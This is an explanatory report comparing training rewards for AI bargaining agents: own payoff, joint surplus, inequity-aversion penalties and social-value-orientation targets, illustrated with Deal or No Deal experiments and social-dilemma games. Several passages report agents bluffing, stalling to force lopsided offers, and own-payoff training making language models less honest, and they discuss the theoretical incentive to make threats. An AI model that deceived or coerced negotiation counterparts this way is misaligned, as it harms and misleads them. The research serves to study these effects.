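# Training bargaining agents on joint welfare, fairness or Nash-product objectives

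## Bargaining problems and training rewards

An AI bargaining agent is a program that negotiates for a person or organisation, its principal, over a price, a contract or the division of some goods. The other party, human or machine, is its counterpart. Developers can build such an agent by reinforcement learning, in which the program negotiates many times, receives a numerical score (the reward) after each negotiation, and learns to raise that score. The reward is usually the principal's own payoff, but researchers have also tried the total gain of both sides, the principal's payoff minus a penalty for unfairness, and measures of how close a deal comes to a fair split. Comparing these rewards requires some bargaining theory and a rough idea of how training works.

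### The bargaining problem

The term "bargaining problem" has a precise meaning in economics that goes back to the mathematician John Nash. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) considers two people who could both gain by cooperating and could do so in more than one way. Both want a deal, but because several are possible, they disagree about which one.

*Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) formally defines a bargaining problem as a set S of payoff pairs (x₁, x₂), one for each agreement the two sides could reach, and a point s = (s₁, s₂), the payoffs if they reach none. A payoff is a number for how much a side values an outcome, and s is called the fallback, or disagreement point. A side's gain from a deal is its payoff minus its fallback, and the joint surplus is the sum of the two gains.

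*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) uses a bag of rice as its example. The buyer can get the same rice on the open market for $2.00 and the seller can sell it there for $1.00, so any price in between leaves both better off. At $1.50 each gains 50 cents, while at $1.90 the seller gains 90 cents and the buyer gains 10. The joint surplus is $1.00 at any price in this range. When two sides bargain only over price, they can divide the surplus or lose it by failing to agree, but they can't increase it.

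When a bargain covers several things at once, the content of the deal changes how much there is to divide. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack swap belongings without money. Under Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. By the values Nash assigned, Bill gives up things worth 8 to him for things worth 20, and Jack gives up things worth 4 to him for things worth 9. Their gains are 12 and 5, for a joint surplus of 17. More than half of that surplus comes from the pen, which is worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack.

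Economists call a deal Pareto-optimal, or efficient, if no other available deal would make one side better off without making the other worse off. Nash's swap is efficient, and so is a version in which Bill keeps the ball, which is worth 2 to him and 1 to Jack. That change raises Bill's gain to 14 and lowers Jack's to 4. There are usually many efficient deals, and the two sides' interests are directly opposed when choosing among them.

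The payoffs in Nash's model have no common unit. Bill's numbers would still describe the same preferences if they were all multiplied by ten, so adding his gain to Jack's (as I did above to get 17) requires an extra assumption about how the two scales compare. A designer who adds both payoffs into one reward makes the same assumption, perhaps without realising it. It is fairly harmless when both sides count in dollars, but much less so when one side counts dollars and the other counts, say, days of delay.

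He also assumed that neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, so if either walks away, nothing happens. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, dropped this restriction and extended the theory to situations where threats can play a role. If one side can credibly commit to harming the other unless it gets its way, the other side's payoff from no deal drops, and offers it would have refused become acceptable.

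Finally, Nash assumed that bargainers know each other's preferences completely. Most real bargainers don't, which gives them a reason to misstate what a deal is worth to them and also makes them lose some deals. Miceli-Barone and colleagues cite a theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, which implies that when both sides' values are private, no voluntary procedure that makes honesty worthwhile can guarantee in general that every mutually beneficial trade goes through.

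### How a reward becomes behaviour

An agent chooses its moves using a policy, which assigns probabilities to the possible next messages and offers given the conversation so far. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the agent plays a negotiation to the end, and the training program computes the reward and updates the policy, making the agent's moves more probable if the reward was high and less probable if it was low. *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) trained its agents this way, comparing each reward with a running average of past rewards. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) used a cruder method on a language model. In each of up to ten rounds, the model played 500 games and was then trained to imitate the dialogues that scored above average.

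Under either method, the designer does not have to specify how the agent should bargain. A tactic becomes more common if negotiations that use it score well, whether it is a clever trade or a lie.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, offer a clean example of an own-payoff reward, meaning a reward equal to the payoff of the agent's own side. They trained a language model to buy products from another language model. When the buyer's budget exceeds the seller's cost, the reward for a completed purchase is

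(budget − price) / (budget − cost),

which is the buyer's share of the joint surplus. With a budget of $50 and a cost of $30, a price of $35 earns 0.75 and a price of $45 earns 0.25. No deal earns 0, and an offer above the budget ends the episode at −1. The seller's gain does not appear as something to be valued. It matters only because a seller who would lose money refuses to sell.

Putting the seller's gain in is easy. Cao and colleagues write the reward of an agent for side A as

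R = αR_A + βR_B,

where R_A and R_B are the two sides' payoffs. With α = 1 and β = 0 this is the own-payoff reward. With α = β = 1 it is the joint-surplus reward, which they call prosocial. Liao and colleagues use a single dial instead: each player's reward is its own score plus λ times the other player's score. At λ = 0 the players are self-interested, at λ = 1 they are full partners, and at λ = −1 each gains exactly as much from the other's loss as from its own success. Adding terms to a reward in order to steer what an agent learns is known as reward shaping. It makes for tidy experiments, since the game, the model and the learning method can all stay fixed while only the reward changes. But the reward is a number inside the training program. The principal of an agent with α = β = 1 still goes home with R_A and nothing else, and a good deal of the later disagreement comes down to this.

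An agent also needs an opponent to train against. One option is self-play, which *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines as interaction with copies or past versions of oneself. OpenAI used self-play to train OpenAI Five, its system for playing the video game Dota 2. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the system played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones, so that it would keep its ability to beat strategies it no longer faced.

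Self-play has much stronger theoretical support in games like chess than in bargaining. Liao and colleagues point out that in certain two-player zero-sum games, self-play is guaranteed to find optimal play given enough model capacity and computation. The guarantee no longer holds when the agent has to cooperate with people, who may not behave like copies of it. Bargaining rewards add another problem because ordinary self-play gives both players the same reward function. An agent trained on the joint surplus therefore practises only with counterparts that are also rewarded for increasing it, and self-play alone can't show how it would fare against a selfish stranger.

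### The Deal or No Deal task

Many of the relevant experiments use a small game, or a variant of it, introduced in *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook AI Research, 2017). Two players see the same pool of five to seven books, hats and balls, and have to divide it by chatting. Each player has private values for the items, which add up to 10 points for the whole pool. Every item is worth something to at least one player and some items are worth something to both, so they cannot both score 10. At the end, each player separately enters the division they think they agreed on. Both score zero if the entries conflict or if the players give up, which they can do after ten turns.

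In one of their games, the pool held four books, two hats and a ball. The first player valued each hat at 5 and everything else at 0. The second valued each book at 1, each hat at 2 and the ball at 2. If each player takes one hat and the second also takes the books and the ball, the scores are 5 and 8, for a total of 13. If the first player takes both hats and the second takes everything else, the scores are 10 and 6, for a total of 16. To find the second deal, each player has to learn something about what the other wants, and the second player has some reason to resist it because it lowers their score from 8 to 6.

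People are decent but not excellent at this game. Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 dialogues between paid online workers, who reached agreement 80.1% of the time and averaged 6.0 points. Their deals were Pareto-optimal 76.9% of the time, so in nearly a quarter of the deals at least one player could have scored more without the other scoring less.

Lewis and colleagues used the agent's own score as the training reward. They describe the training as self-play, but the agent practiced against a frozen model that imitated human players, because updating both sides made their language drift from English. Their strongest agent, which also simulated possible continuations of the dialogue before speaking, reached agreement in 94.4% of games against the frozen model but only 57.2% against people, who often preferred zero points to giving in to a stubborn opponent.

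Other researchers have kept the basic game but changed some details. Cao and colleagues replaced the items with peppers, cherries and strawberries and had agents exchange formal proposals or strings of arbitrary symbols instead of English. Liao and colleagues kept the original items and added the λ parameter. In their cooperative version, both players receive the sum of the two scores, and the highest possible reward is 19 because at most one player can score 10.

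### Four deals

A smaller example is enough to compare the objectives. Sides A and B can agree on one of four deals, and both get zero if they agree on none.

| | Payoff to A | Payoff to B |
|---|---|---|
| Deal 1 | 22 | 1 |
| Deal 2 | 20 | 4 |
| Deal 3 | 14 | 8 |
| Deal 4 | 10 | 10 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 |

The payoffs are on a common scale, and since the fallback is (0, 0), each side's payoff is also its gain. Both sides prefer any of the four deals to no deal. All four are Pareto-optimal, because every step down the table costs A something and brings B something. (Nash also allowed lotteries over deals. The example leaves them out, though no lottery over the other three would be better for both sides than any deal shown here.)

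With an own-payoff reward, A's agent scores highest at deal 1 and B's agent scores highest at deal 4. The outcome between two such agents depends on the rules and on how well each bargains. If neither gives way, both get nothing. If A can make a final take-it-or-leave-it offer, A should offer deal 1, and a B that wants only points should accept, because 1 point is more than 0. Cao and colleagues saw this pattern in games with a fixed limit of ten turns. The agent with the last offer could stall until the end and then propose a lopsided split that the other had to accept. They made the limit random to prevent this.

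The alternative objectives score the same four rows differently from A's own payoff and from one another, and they do not all give the highest score to the same deal.

The reason to want an alternative is that an agent rewarded only for its own share may learn to take value where it could have created some. Liu and colleagues describe the "negotiator's dilemma", a term from negotiation research, as the tension between claiming as much as possible for oneself and leaving the other side enough to agree to a deal. Bluffing is one way to claim more. In the game with the four books, the first player, one of Lewis and colleagues' agents, began by demanding the books, which were worthless to it, so that it could later "concede" them in exchange for the hats. The players still reached the deal with the highest total, so this bluff wasted nothing. But bluffing won't always be so harmless. Miceli-Barone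 and colleagues found that own-payoff training made language models less honest and, when one model learned both roles against itself, lowered the two sides' total gain. Neither experiment involved threats, and the concern about those comes from theory, where an agent that values only its own payoff has every reason to worsen its counterpart's fallback if it can do so credibly and at little loss to itself.

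There are four views on how to reward a bargaining agent. Some would reward it for the joint surplus, so that it looks for the deal that creates the most value, whoever receives it. A more cautious proposal rewards the principal's own payoff but subtracts a penalty when the split is too uneven, an idea economists call inequity aversion. Others would include a standard of fair division in the reward, using either the Nash product (the two sides' gains multiplied together) or closeness to some fair split. Still others hold that the agent should serve only its own side, because that is what its principal wants and the counterpart can have an agent too.

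## The case for rewarding the joint surplus

Bargains waste value partly because each side knows only its own preferences and may lose by revealing them. A buyer who admits that delivery by Friday matters a great deal lets the seller charge more for it. Supporters of the joint-surplus reward want to remove this reason for secrecy. If both agents receive the sum of the two payoffs, neither can gain by misleading the other, because a false claim either changes nothing or leads to a worse division that lowers both agents' scores.

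When agents bargain over items, the joint surplus is highest when each item goes to the side that values it most. Cao and colleagues report a game between two agents rewarded for joint surplus, with four peppers, five cherries and a strawberry to divide. A pepper was worth 1 to agent A and 7 to agent B, a cherry 7 to A and 0 to B, and the strawberry 9 to A and 10 to B. A first proposed to keep the cherries and the strawberry, which would have given A 44 points and B 28, a total of 72. After a message from B, A proposed to keep only the cherries. That gave A 35 and B 38, a total of 73, which was the highest possible. An agent rewarded only for its own payoff would have no reason to give up 9 points so that its counterpart could gain 10.

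*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) also uses the weighted sum αR_A + βR_B, which gives the joint-surplus reward when both weights are 1. The paper takes the sum from social psychology, where the weights describe a person's "social value orientation", or how much they care about their own payoffs and other people's.

The four deals from the previous section have totals of 23, 24, 22 and 20, so deal 2 earns the highest joint-surplus reward. Both agents receive this same reward, so they both prefer deal 2 and have nothing to haggle over. If each agent gives only partial weight to the other side's points, they may still prefer different deals. In moving from deal 1, A's favourite, to deal 2, A loses 2 points and B gains 3. If A's agent gives A's points a weight of α = 1, it prefers deal 2 only if β, its weight on B's points, is above 2/3.

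Even if the agents are honest with each other, a principal can gain by overstating its values to its own agent, because it still wants the items for itself. If both agents pass on the values they were given, a principal who claims that everything is worth 10 will get nearly everything. Cao and colleagues avoided this problem because their game assigned the values.

### Agents that began without a language

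Cao and colleagues ran their experiments in 2018 with small neural networks that started with no language. Each game had between zero and five of each fruit, drawn at random, and each agent had private values for the fruit from 0 to 10. The agents took turns until one accepted the other's latest proposal, and both got nothing if they ran out of turns. The first experiment paired agents rewarded for their own payoffs and trained them for 500,000 rounds of 128 games each. The second paired agents rewarded for their joint surplus.

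The researchers also varied what the agents could exchange. One channel showed each agent the other's formal proposals. Another carried strings of symbols that initially had no meaning, and the sender could lie in them. When the proposal channel was closed, agents had to accept or refuse a division they couldn't see.

The table gives the sum of the two payoffs as a share of the highest sum possible with the items in the pool. Each figure is an average over 20 training runs with different random seeds and 128 games per run.

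| What the agents could exchange | Own-payoff pairs | Joint-surplus pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Symbols only | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Symbols and proposals | 0.87 | 0.92 |

With symbols only, own-payoff pairs reached 0.75 and joint-surplus pairs reached 0.99. Cao and colleagues took this as evidence that agents need to be cooperative for a language to emerge between them. They then trained a separate program to guess the agents' private values from the messages. It guessed agent B's values correctly 81% of the time for joint-surplus pairs and 25% for own-payoff pairs, compared with 20% for a program that saw no messages. Agent A's messages carried almost no information under either reward. In the joint-surplus pairs, B had learned to announce its values and A to work out the best division from them, as supporters of this reward would predict.

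But without any communication, the joint-surplus pairs already scored 0.95, 18 points more than the own-payoff pairs. Communication added only 4 more points.

Some arithmetic explains how joint-surplus pairs could do so well without communicating. An item is worth 5 on average to any one agent, while the higher of the two agents' values averages about 6.8. If one agent takes everything, the pair gets about 73% of the maximum. That is close to what the own-payoff pairs scored without visible proposals, and Cao and colleagues found those agents taking turns at random to claim the whole pool. If an agent instead keeps only the items it values above 5 and leaves the rest to its counterpart, the average rises to about 6.4 per item, or 93% of the maximum, even though the agent has learned nothing about what its counterpart wants. A joint-surplus agent has a reason to follow this rule, but an own-payoff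 agent would lose points by leaving an item behind, and a counterpart that can't see the offer won't be any more likely to accept it.

So most of the gain came from agents not taking items they had little use for, which requires no bargaining. The odd rule that agents accept offers unseen also explains much of the own-payoff pairs' low score. When agents could see both symbols and proposals, the gap shrank to 5 points (0.87 against 0.92). Own-payoff agents that exchanged proposals each got more than half of what the whole pool was worth to them. Selfish agents with visible, binding offers therefore traded reasonably well, and the joint-surplus reward improved modestly on that.

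The joint-surplus pairs did slightly worse with proposals than with no communication, which is strange because they could have ignored the proposals. Cao and colleagues attribute at least part of this to the training method. When they gave the agents a full ten turns, pairs with only the proposal channel did better than pairs with no communication.

### Language models and human partners

Liao and colleagues asked a similar question in 2024 about a model already fluent in English. They used GPT-3.5, at the time the most capable model that outsiders could fine-tune, and trained it separately on three versions of Deal or No Deal. The versions differed only in λ, the weight on the other player's score, which was 1 in the cooperative version, 0 in the ordinary one and −1 in the strictly competitive one. After training, 60 online workers played against the models, producing 1,175 dialogues across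 all the human experiments.

| Before → after self-play training | Own payoff (λ = 0) | Joint surplus (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score with a copy of itself | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.7 → 12.1 |
| Mean score with people (best round) | 0.8 → 4.9 | 4.6 → 11.6 |
| Games with a copy that ended in agreement | 6.8% → 96.4% | 6.8% → 91.0% |
| Games with people that ended in agreement | 13.3% → 76.5% | 32.7% → 64.0% |
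| Games with a copy that ended in an efficient deal | 2.2% → 46.0% | 5.8% → 89.6% |
| Games with people that ended in an efficient deal | 8.9% → 49.0% | 16.3% → 38.0% |

When GPT-3.5 played a copy of itself, its scores rose 14-fold under the own-payoff reward and 17-fold under the joint-surplus reward. When it played people, they rose 6-fold and 2.5-fold, respectively. These multiples are large mainly because GPT-3.5 could barely finish a game before training. It invented items, contradicted itself and broke the rules. Liao and colleagues attribute almost all of the improvement to more completed games and found little sign that the models had learned to negotiate better. When they first fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on a few hundred completed games, so that it started out competent, self-play raised scores with people by only 6% in the cooperative version and at most 38% in the ordinary version.

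The two columns of scores are on different scales because a joint-surplus player receives both sides' points. Doubling the own-payoff score of 5.8 gives a total of 11.6 per game, compared with 12.1 for the joint-surplus models. The difference is small partly because the joint-surplus models more often failed to agree. Per completed deal, the totals were roughly 12 and 13.3, compared with an average of 15 for perfect cooperative play. The joint-surplus models had nearly stopped making wasteful deals with their copies, but their total was still noticeably below the highest possible.

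The advantage in efficient deals did not carry over to people. After ten rounds of training, 38.0% of cooperative games with people ended in an efficient deal, against 49.0% of ordinary games. The length of the dialogues may be one cause. Joint-surplus training made them much longer, while own-payoff training made them shorter. The models trained on joint surplus often recited their exact values, as they should in theory. Liao and colleagues noticed that people sometimes didn't finish reading very long messages and then submitted a proposal that didn't match. The score of 11.6 was also a peak, and scores had started to fall before the tenth round.

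The human results also don't show how a joint-surplus agent fares against selfish people, because the people who played with the joint-surplus model had the same goal as the model. Liao and colleagues paid workers 10 cents per point of the joint score in the cooperative game, compared with 20 cents per point of their own score in the ordinary one.

Liao and colleagues had GPT-4 flag messages that misstated a value, proposed an impossible division or contradicted an earlier agreement. The share of such messages fell from 24% to 4% with joint-surplus training and from 27% to 6% with own-payoff training. The count doesn't separate lies from mistakes, so most of the drop could come from the model becoming less confused rather than more honest. Still, in this game, the own-payoff models became mostly accurate without a cooperative reward.

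The strictly competitive version, in which neither player has a reason to agree to a deal that favours its opponent, failed. The models learned to reach agreement with copies of themselves, but by a peculiar convention in which each wrote down the items the other player should get. This was useless with anyone who didn't share it, and in preliminary tests about 95% of games with people ended without a deal.

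### Shared rewards in newer models

Newer experiments suggest that training an agent only on its own payoff can leave joint value unclaimed. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) trained language models as sellers in negotiations over several contract terms. For models with 12 and 31 billion parameters, the buyers' losses equalled 88% and 93% of the sellers' gains, and training had no detectable effect on the two sides' combined payoff. When the learning rate was three times as high, the buyers' losses fell to 55% and 48% of the sellers' gains, and the combined payoff rose. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model and has no obvious connection to bargaining. Own-payoff training can therefore find new value, but it didn't do so reliably in these runs. The breakdown was exploratory, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

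The joint-surplus reward is much less useful when price is the only issue, because the price only divides the surplus. The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained extracted more than twice the surplus that far larger models did. A joint-surplus reward would count that gain only to the extent that it came from closing more deals.

Many real disputes have no point values to add up, but another model can grade the result instead. Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Negotiate*, trained a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open-weight language model, on 1,100 invented dilemmas. In one of them, a therapist learns from a client that an innocent person is in prison for the client's crime. One copy of the model argues for confidentiality and the other for justice. The dialogue lasts up to seven rounds and ends early if a judge model (GPT-4o-mini) finds that both have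 accepted the same concrete plan. It doesn't count as agreement if one side gives in grudgingly. The first copy then writes up the plan and the judge scores it from 0 to 5, with 0 for failure to agree.

The program uses that score to train the model on the words of the negotiation and not the write-up, so the model has to improve how it reaches agreements. Only the first copy learns, while the second is a frozen duplicate of the current model. During training, the share of test dialogues ending in agreement rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. A different judge, GPT-5.2, compared the trained model's conflict resolution with the original's. Among the cases where its verdict was consistent, it preferred the trained model in 57% or 63%, depending on how the models chose their words. The same judge usually preferred the original to a model trained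 on the same objective without negotiation, so practice in negotiating may have helped. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate the effect of this practice from the effects of the dilemmas or the opposing roles.

Both sides share a single goal here, as with the joint-surplus reward, but the judge rates how far the plan advances "Collective Agency", which its designers define through knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality, rather than adding up how well the plan serves each side. A plan could score 5 while giving the advocate of confidentiality very little. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may be premature compromise, and they suggest measuring each side's satisfaction in future work. The result is evidence that a shared score assigned by a judge can train models to settle disputes more readily, but it does not yet show that the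 settlements create more value for both parties.

Other researchers have trained language models to cooperate without bargaining. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) has one model play every member of a team whose members hold different information. The model earns rewards for sharing useful facts, asking for them and getting its own final answer right. This rewards candour directly, whereas the joint-surplus reward encourages it only indirectly. In *MARSHAL* (2025), models that trained only on tic-tac-toe and a simplified form of poker scored poorly at Hanabi, a card game in which all players win or lose together, so skill in competition evidently doesn't carry over to cooperation. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) defines a true sum-of-rewards version for language models.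 This report later covers how that version performs against greedy counterparts.

### Who gets the surplus

The obvious objection is that a sum ignores who gets what. Deal 2 gives A 20 and B 4, and B might reasonably ask why its own agent favors that deal.

If the payoffs are in money, A can take deal 2 and pay B 8, which leaves each with 12. Both are then better off than at deal 4, the even split of 10 each. Starting from deal 2, a payment of 5 from A to B gives them 15 and 9, which beats the 14 and 8 of deal 3, and a payment of 2.5 from B to A gives 22.5 and 1.5, which beats deal 1. In general, when the two sides can pay each other freely, both can do better than at any deal with less than the highest total. On this view, the agents should maximize the total and use a payment to divide it.

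I find this the most persuasive argument for the joint-surplus reward, but it depends on someone other than the agents arranging the payment. A payment takes from one side what it gives to the other, so the sum is 24 with or without it. An agent trained on the sum therefore has no reason to ask for money on its principal's behalf or to refuse an outrageous demand from the other side. The principals would have to agree on a rule beforehand, such as an equal split of the surplus. Each principal would then have a reason to understate what the deal is worth to them, which would bring back the secrecy that the reward was supposed to remove.

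Sometimes payment isn't possible. Nash's Bill and Jack had no money, and a side that is short of cash can't compensate the other, however much it gains from the deal. Without a common unit, which deal has the highest total depends on how the designer scaled the payoffs.

Repeated dealings can partly replace payments. Piche and colleagues use a game in which two players divide coins over many rounds. In each round, both players draw a rock-paper-scissors hand, which determines how much the coins are worth to them. The total value is highest when all the coins go to whoever values them more. The other player gets nothing that round, but the next draw may favour them, and over many rounds both do better than if they split the coins evenly each time.

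This works because different deals favour different parties. If A and B faced the same four deals a hundred times and always took deal 2, A would end up with 2,000 and B with 400, and the gap would grow with every round. Repetition also wouldn't help a small supplier whose needs always count for less than those of its large customer. A one-off sale has no later rounds in which to return a favour. Repetition may also help own-payoff agents. Cao and colleagues suspect that their selfish agents might have learned to communicate if they had met repeatedly, because a player could then punish a partner whose messages were false.

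Rewarding joint surplus can also lead an agent to accept a deal that leaves its principal worse off than no deal. Suppose a fifth deal gave A 26 and B −1. Its total of 25 is the highest of the five, so an agent trained on joint surplus would accept it for B, even though B would do better by walking away. This problem can't arise in Deal or No Deal because no player's item score can fall below zero, the payoff for no deal. A developer could forbid the agent to accept anything worse than its principal's fallback. This would protect B from a loss but still leave B with 4 out of 24.

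## The case for own payoff with a concern for fairness

To avoid splits as lopsided as deal 2, some researchers base the reward on the principal's own payoff and subtract a penalty when one side ends up far ahead of the other. The agent still works for its principal, but it has reason to refuse a very small share and to avoid demanding nearly everything.

People often bargain as if they had such a reward. The best-known evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. If both cared only about money, the proposer would offer almost nothing and the responder would accept. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, reviewed experiments from several countries and found that most proposers offered between 40% and 50% of the money, hardly anyone offered less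 than 20%, and responders often rejected low offers. An agent that learns to demand 95% of the surplus will do badly against such responders.

### Envy and guilt

Fehr and Schmidt published a simple model of this behaviour in 1999. With two players, the value of an outcome to player i is

U_i = x_i − α max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β max(x_i − x_j, 0),

where x_i is the player's own payoff and x_j is the other player's. (These are not the α and β of the weighted sum in the previous sections.) Only one penalty can apply at a time. A player who is behind loses α for every point of the gap, and a player who is ahead loses β for every point. Researchers often call α the envy weight and β the guilt weight. If both are zero, the formula reduces to the player's own payoff.

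Suppose a player who is ahead can give the other player a dollar. This costs the giver a dollar and narrows the gap by two, so a player with a guilt weight of β = 0.5 is indifferent. At β = 1, the player would be willing to burn a dollar to shrink the lead. Fehr and Schmidt found this implausible and required β to be below 1. They set no upper limit on the envy weight, α. A player who is behind and has α = 4 will give up a dollar if that costs the other player $1.25. Fehr and Schmidt also assumed that α is at least as large as β, since people in an earlier study minded being behind more than being ahead.

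Rearranging the formula makes it easier to compare with the joint-surplus reward. For an agent that is ahead, it becomes

U_i = (1 − β)x_i + βx_j,

which is a weighted sum of the two payoffs. At β = 0.5 both sides' points count equally, so the agent ranks deals exactly as a joint-surplus agent would. Above 0.5 it cares more about the counterpart's points than about its own principal's. For an agent that is behind, the formula becomes (1 + α)x_i − αx_j, and the agent gains whenever the counterpart loses, which also gives it a motive to do harm.

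### Choosing the weights

In the four-deal example, A is ahead or level in every deal, so only the guilt weight, β, matters for A's agent. The table gives the agent's reward at four values of β.

| | Payoffs (A, B) | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.65 | β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal 1 | 22, 1 | **15.7** | 11.5 | 8.35 | 7.3 |
| Deal 2 | 20, 4 | 15.2 | **12** | 9.6 | 8.8 |
| Deal 3 | 14, 8 | 12.2 | 11 | **10.1** | 9.8 |
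| Deal 4 | 10, 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | **10** |

A different deal scores highest in each column. The agent switches from deal 1 to deal 2 at β = 0.4, to deal 3 at 0.6 and to deal 4 at about 0.67. "Own payoff with a concern for fairness" therefore covers several objectives, and the designer's choice of β determines whether A gets 22 points or 10. A small error in β can change the outcome, since the agent chooses deal 3 only between 0.6 and 0.67.

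The problem is worse when the two sides bargain only over price. Every dollar one side gains then costs the other a dollar, so an agent with β just below 0.5 aims for the whole surplus and one with β just above 0.5 aims for exactly half. No value of β makes an agent aim for a 60–40 split. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, point out the same jump in the dictator game, where one player divides a sum and the other has no say. Real people often choose a split in between.

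People's weights vary a great deal, which makes them hard for a designer to copy. Nunnari and Pozzi combined 289 estimates from 40 articles and found average weights of 0.467 for envy and 0.331 for guilt. About 40% of the envy estimates were zero or negative. In studies that measured both weights, envy was larger only about 40% of the time, contrary to the original assumption. The results also depended on the task and where participants came from, and the field has no agreed values.

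Suppose the designer uses the averages anyway. With a guilt weight of 0.331, A's agent picks deal 1, just as a purely selfish agent would. The envy weight has a larger effect. With α = 0.467, B's agent prefers no deal to deal 1 or deal 2, but would accept deal 3. This protects its principal better than the joint-surplus reward does, but if A refuses to go beyond deal 2, B gets 0 points instead of 4.

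Envy on one side can also restrain a selfish agent on the other. To match the ultimatum experiments, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30% of people have no envy, 30% have α = 0.5, 30% have α = 1 and 10% have α = 4. Suppose A's agent cares only about its own points and makes one final offer to a B drawn at random from this population. Only the 30% without envy accept deal 1 or deal 2, so these offers earn A an average of 6.6 and 6 points. Everyone except the most envious 10% accepts deal 3, which earns an average of 12.6, and everyone accepts deal 4, which earns 10. The selfish agent should therefore offer deal 3, which a designer could otherwise obtain only by setting β within that narrow range. So an agent may not need a fairness term to make fair offers if it has learned that its counterparts refuse unfair ones.

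The formula also requires a decision about what counts as equal. Fehr and Schmidt use equal payoffs because their subjects were strangers who entered the laboratory as equals and received their roles at random. A supplier and a customer who have invested different amounts in a project might not accept that benchmark. The formula also compares the two payoffs directly, so it needs a common unit, as the joint-surplus reward does.

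### Experiments with groups

Researchers first used the formula as a training reward in games where a group shares resources. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), Hughes, Leibo and colleagues trained groups of five agents in two simple video games. An agent earned a point for every apple it ate. It could also fine another agent, which subtracted 1 point from its own score and 50 from the target's.

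In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to remove waste from the water supply. Each agent does better by staying to eat while others clean. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. Each agent gains by eating quickly, although the group does better if everyone holds back.

The original formula compares final payoffs, but agents in these games earn points at different moments. If an agent compared only the current moment's points, it would feel guilty every time it ate an apple. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave each player a running total that fades with time,

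e_t = γλ e_(t−1) + r_t,

where r_t is what the player earned at step t and γλ is a number that sets how fast old rewards fade. At γλ = 0.9, an apple eaten ten steps ago would count for about 0.35. The envy and guilt penalties apply to the gaps between these totals, averaged over the other four players, and the agent's current points stay in the reward unchanged.

Guilt worked well in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two came to clean regularly, and the group collected far more apples than groups of agents rewarded only for their own apples. An agent that is ahead can reduce its guilt by cleaning, because cleaning produces apples for the others, and agents learn this quickly by trial and error. Envy didn't help, because fining an agent for getting ahead doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

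In Harvest the result was nearly the reverse. Guilt helped a little when all five agents felt it. Envy helped much more, even when only one of the five was envious, because that agent fined whoever was eating too fast. But the fines wasted a large part of what the agents gained by preserving the apples. Guilt avoided this waste in Cleanup, but it worked only when most of the agents felt guilt.

Hughes and colleagues also tested why the penalties worked. The harm from overeating comes long after the act, and learning programs have trouble connecting the two. The envy and guilt penalties come almost at once, so they can act as an early warning. When the researchers delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared. This result may not carry over to bargaining. In Deal or No Deal, players receive all their points at the end, so a fairness penalty can't come before the payoff it is supposed to correct.

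McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the two weights with a target. They treated social value orientation, the psychological measure behind the weighted sum in the previous section, as an angle. The angle of an outcome is the arctangent of the others' average reward divided by one's own. It is 0° if the agent gets everything, 45° if rewards are equal and 90° if the others get everything. The training reward is

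U = r − w × |target angle − actual angle|,

where r is the agent's own reward and w sets how much a miss costs.

For A, the four deals have angles of about 3°, 11°, 30° and 45°. A designer who wants deal 3 can set the target at 30° and give w any value above about a third of a point per degree. That is easier than finding a guilt weight between 0.6 and 0.67, and it lets the designer ask for an uneven split, though the designer still has to decide which one.

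McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents on Cleanup and a variant of Harvest, drawing five at a time to play together. All the agents had the same target in some populations, while in others the targets varied around an average. The table shows total rewards per game and an equality score, which is 1 when all agents earn the same amount.

| Targets in the population | Harvest variant: total | Equality | Cleanup: total | Equality |
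|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° (equal shares) | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° (everything to others) | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Agents that all aimed for equal shares earned little more than selfish ones. In the Harvest variant, their shares were almost equal but small. A penalty for inequality doesn't by itself reward agents for creating value, and in bargaining the most equal outcome available may be no deal.

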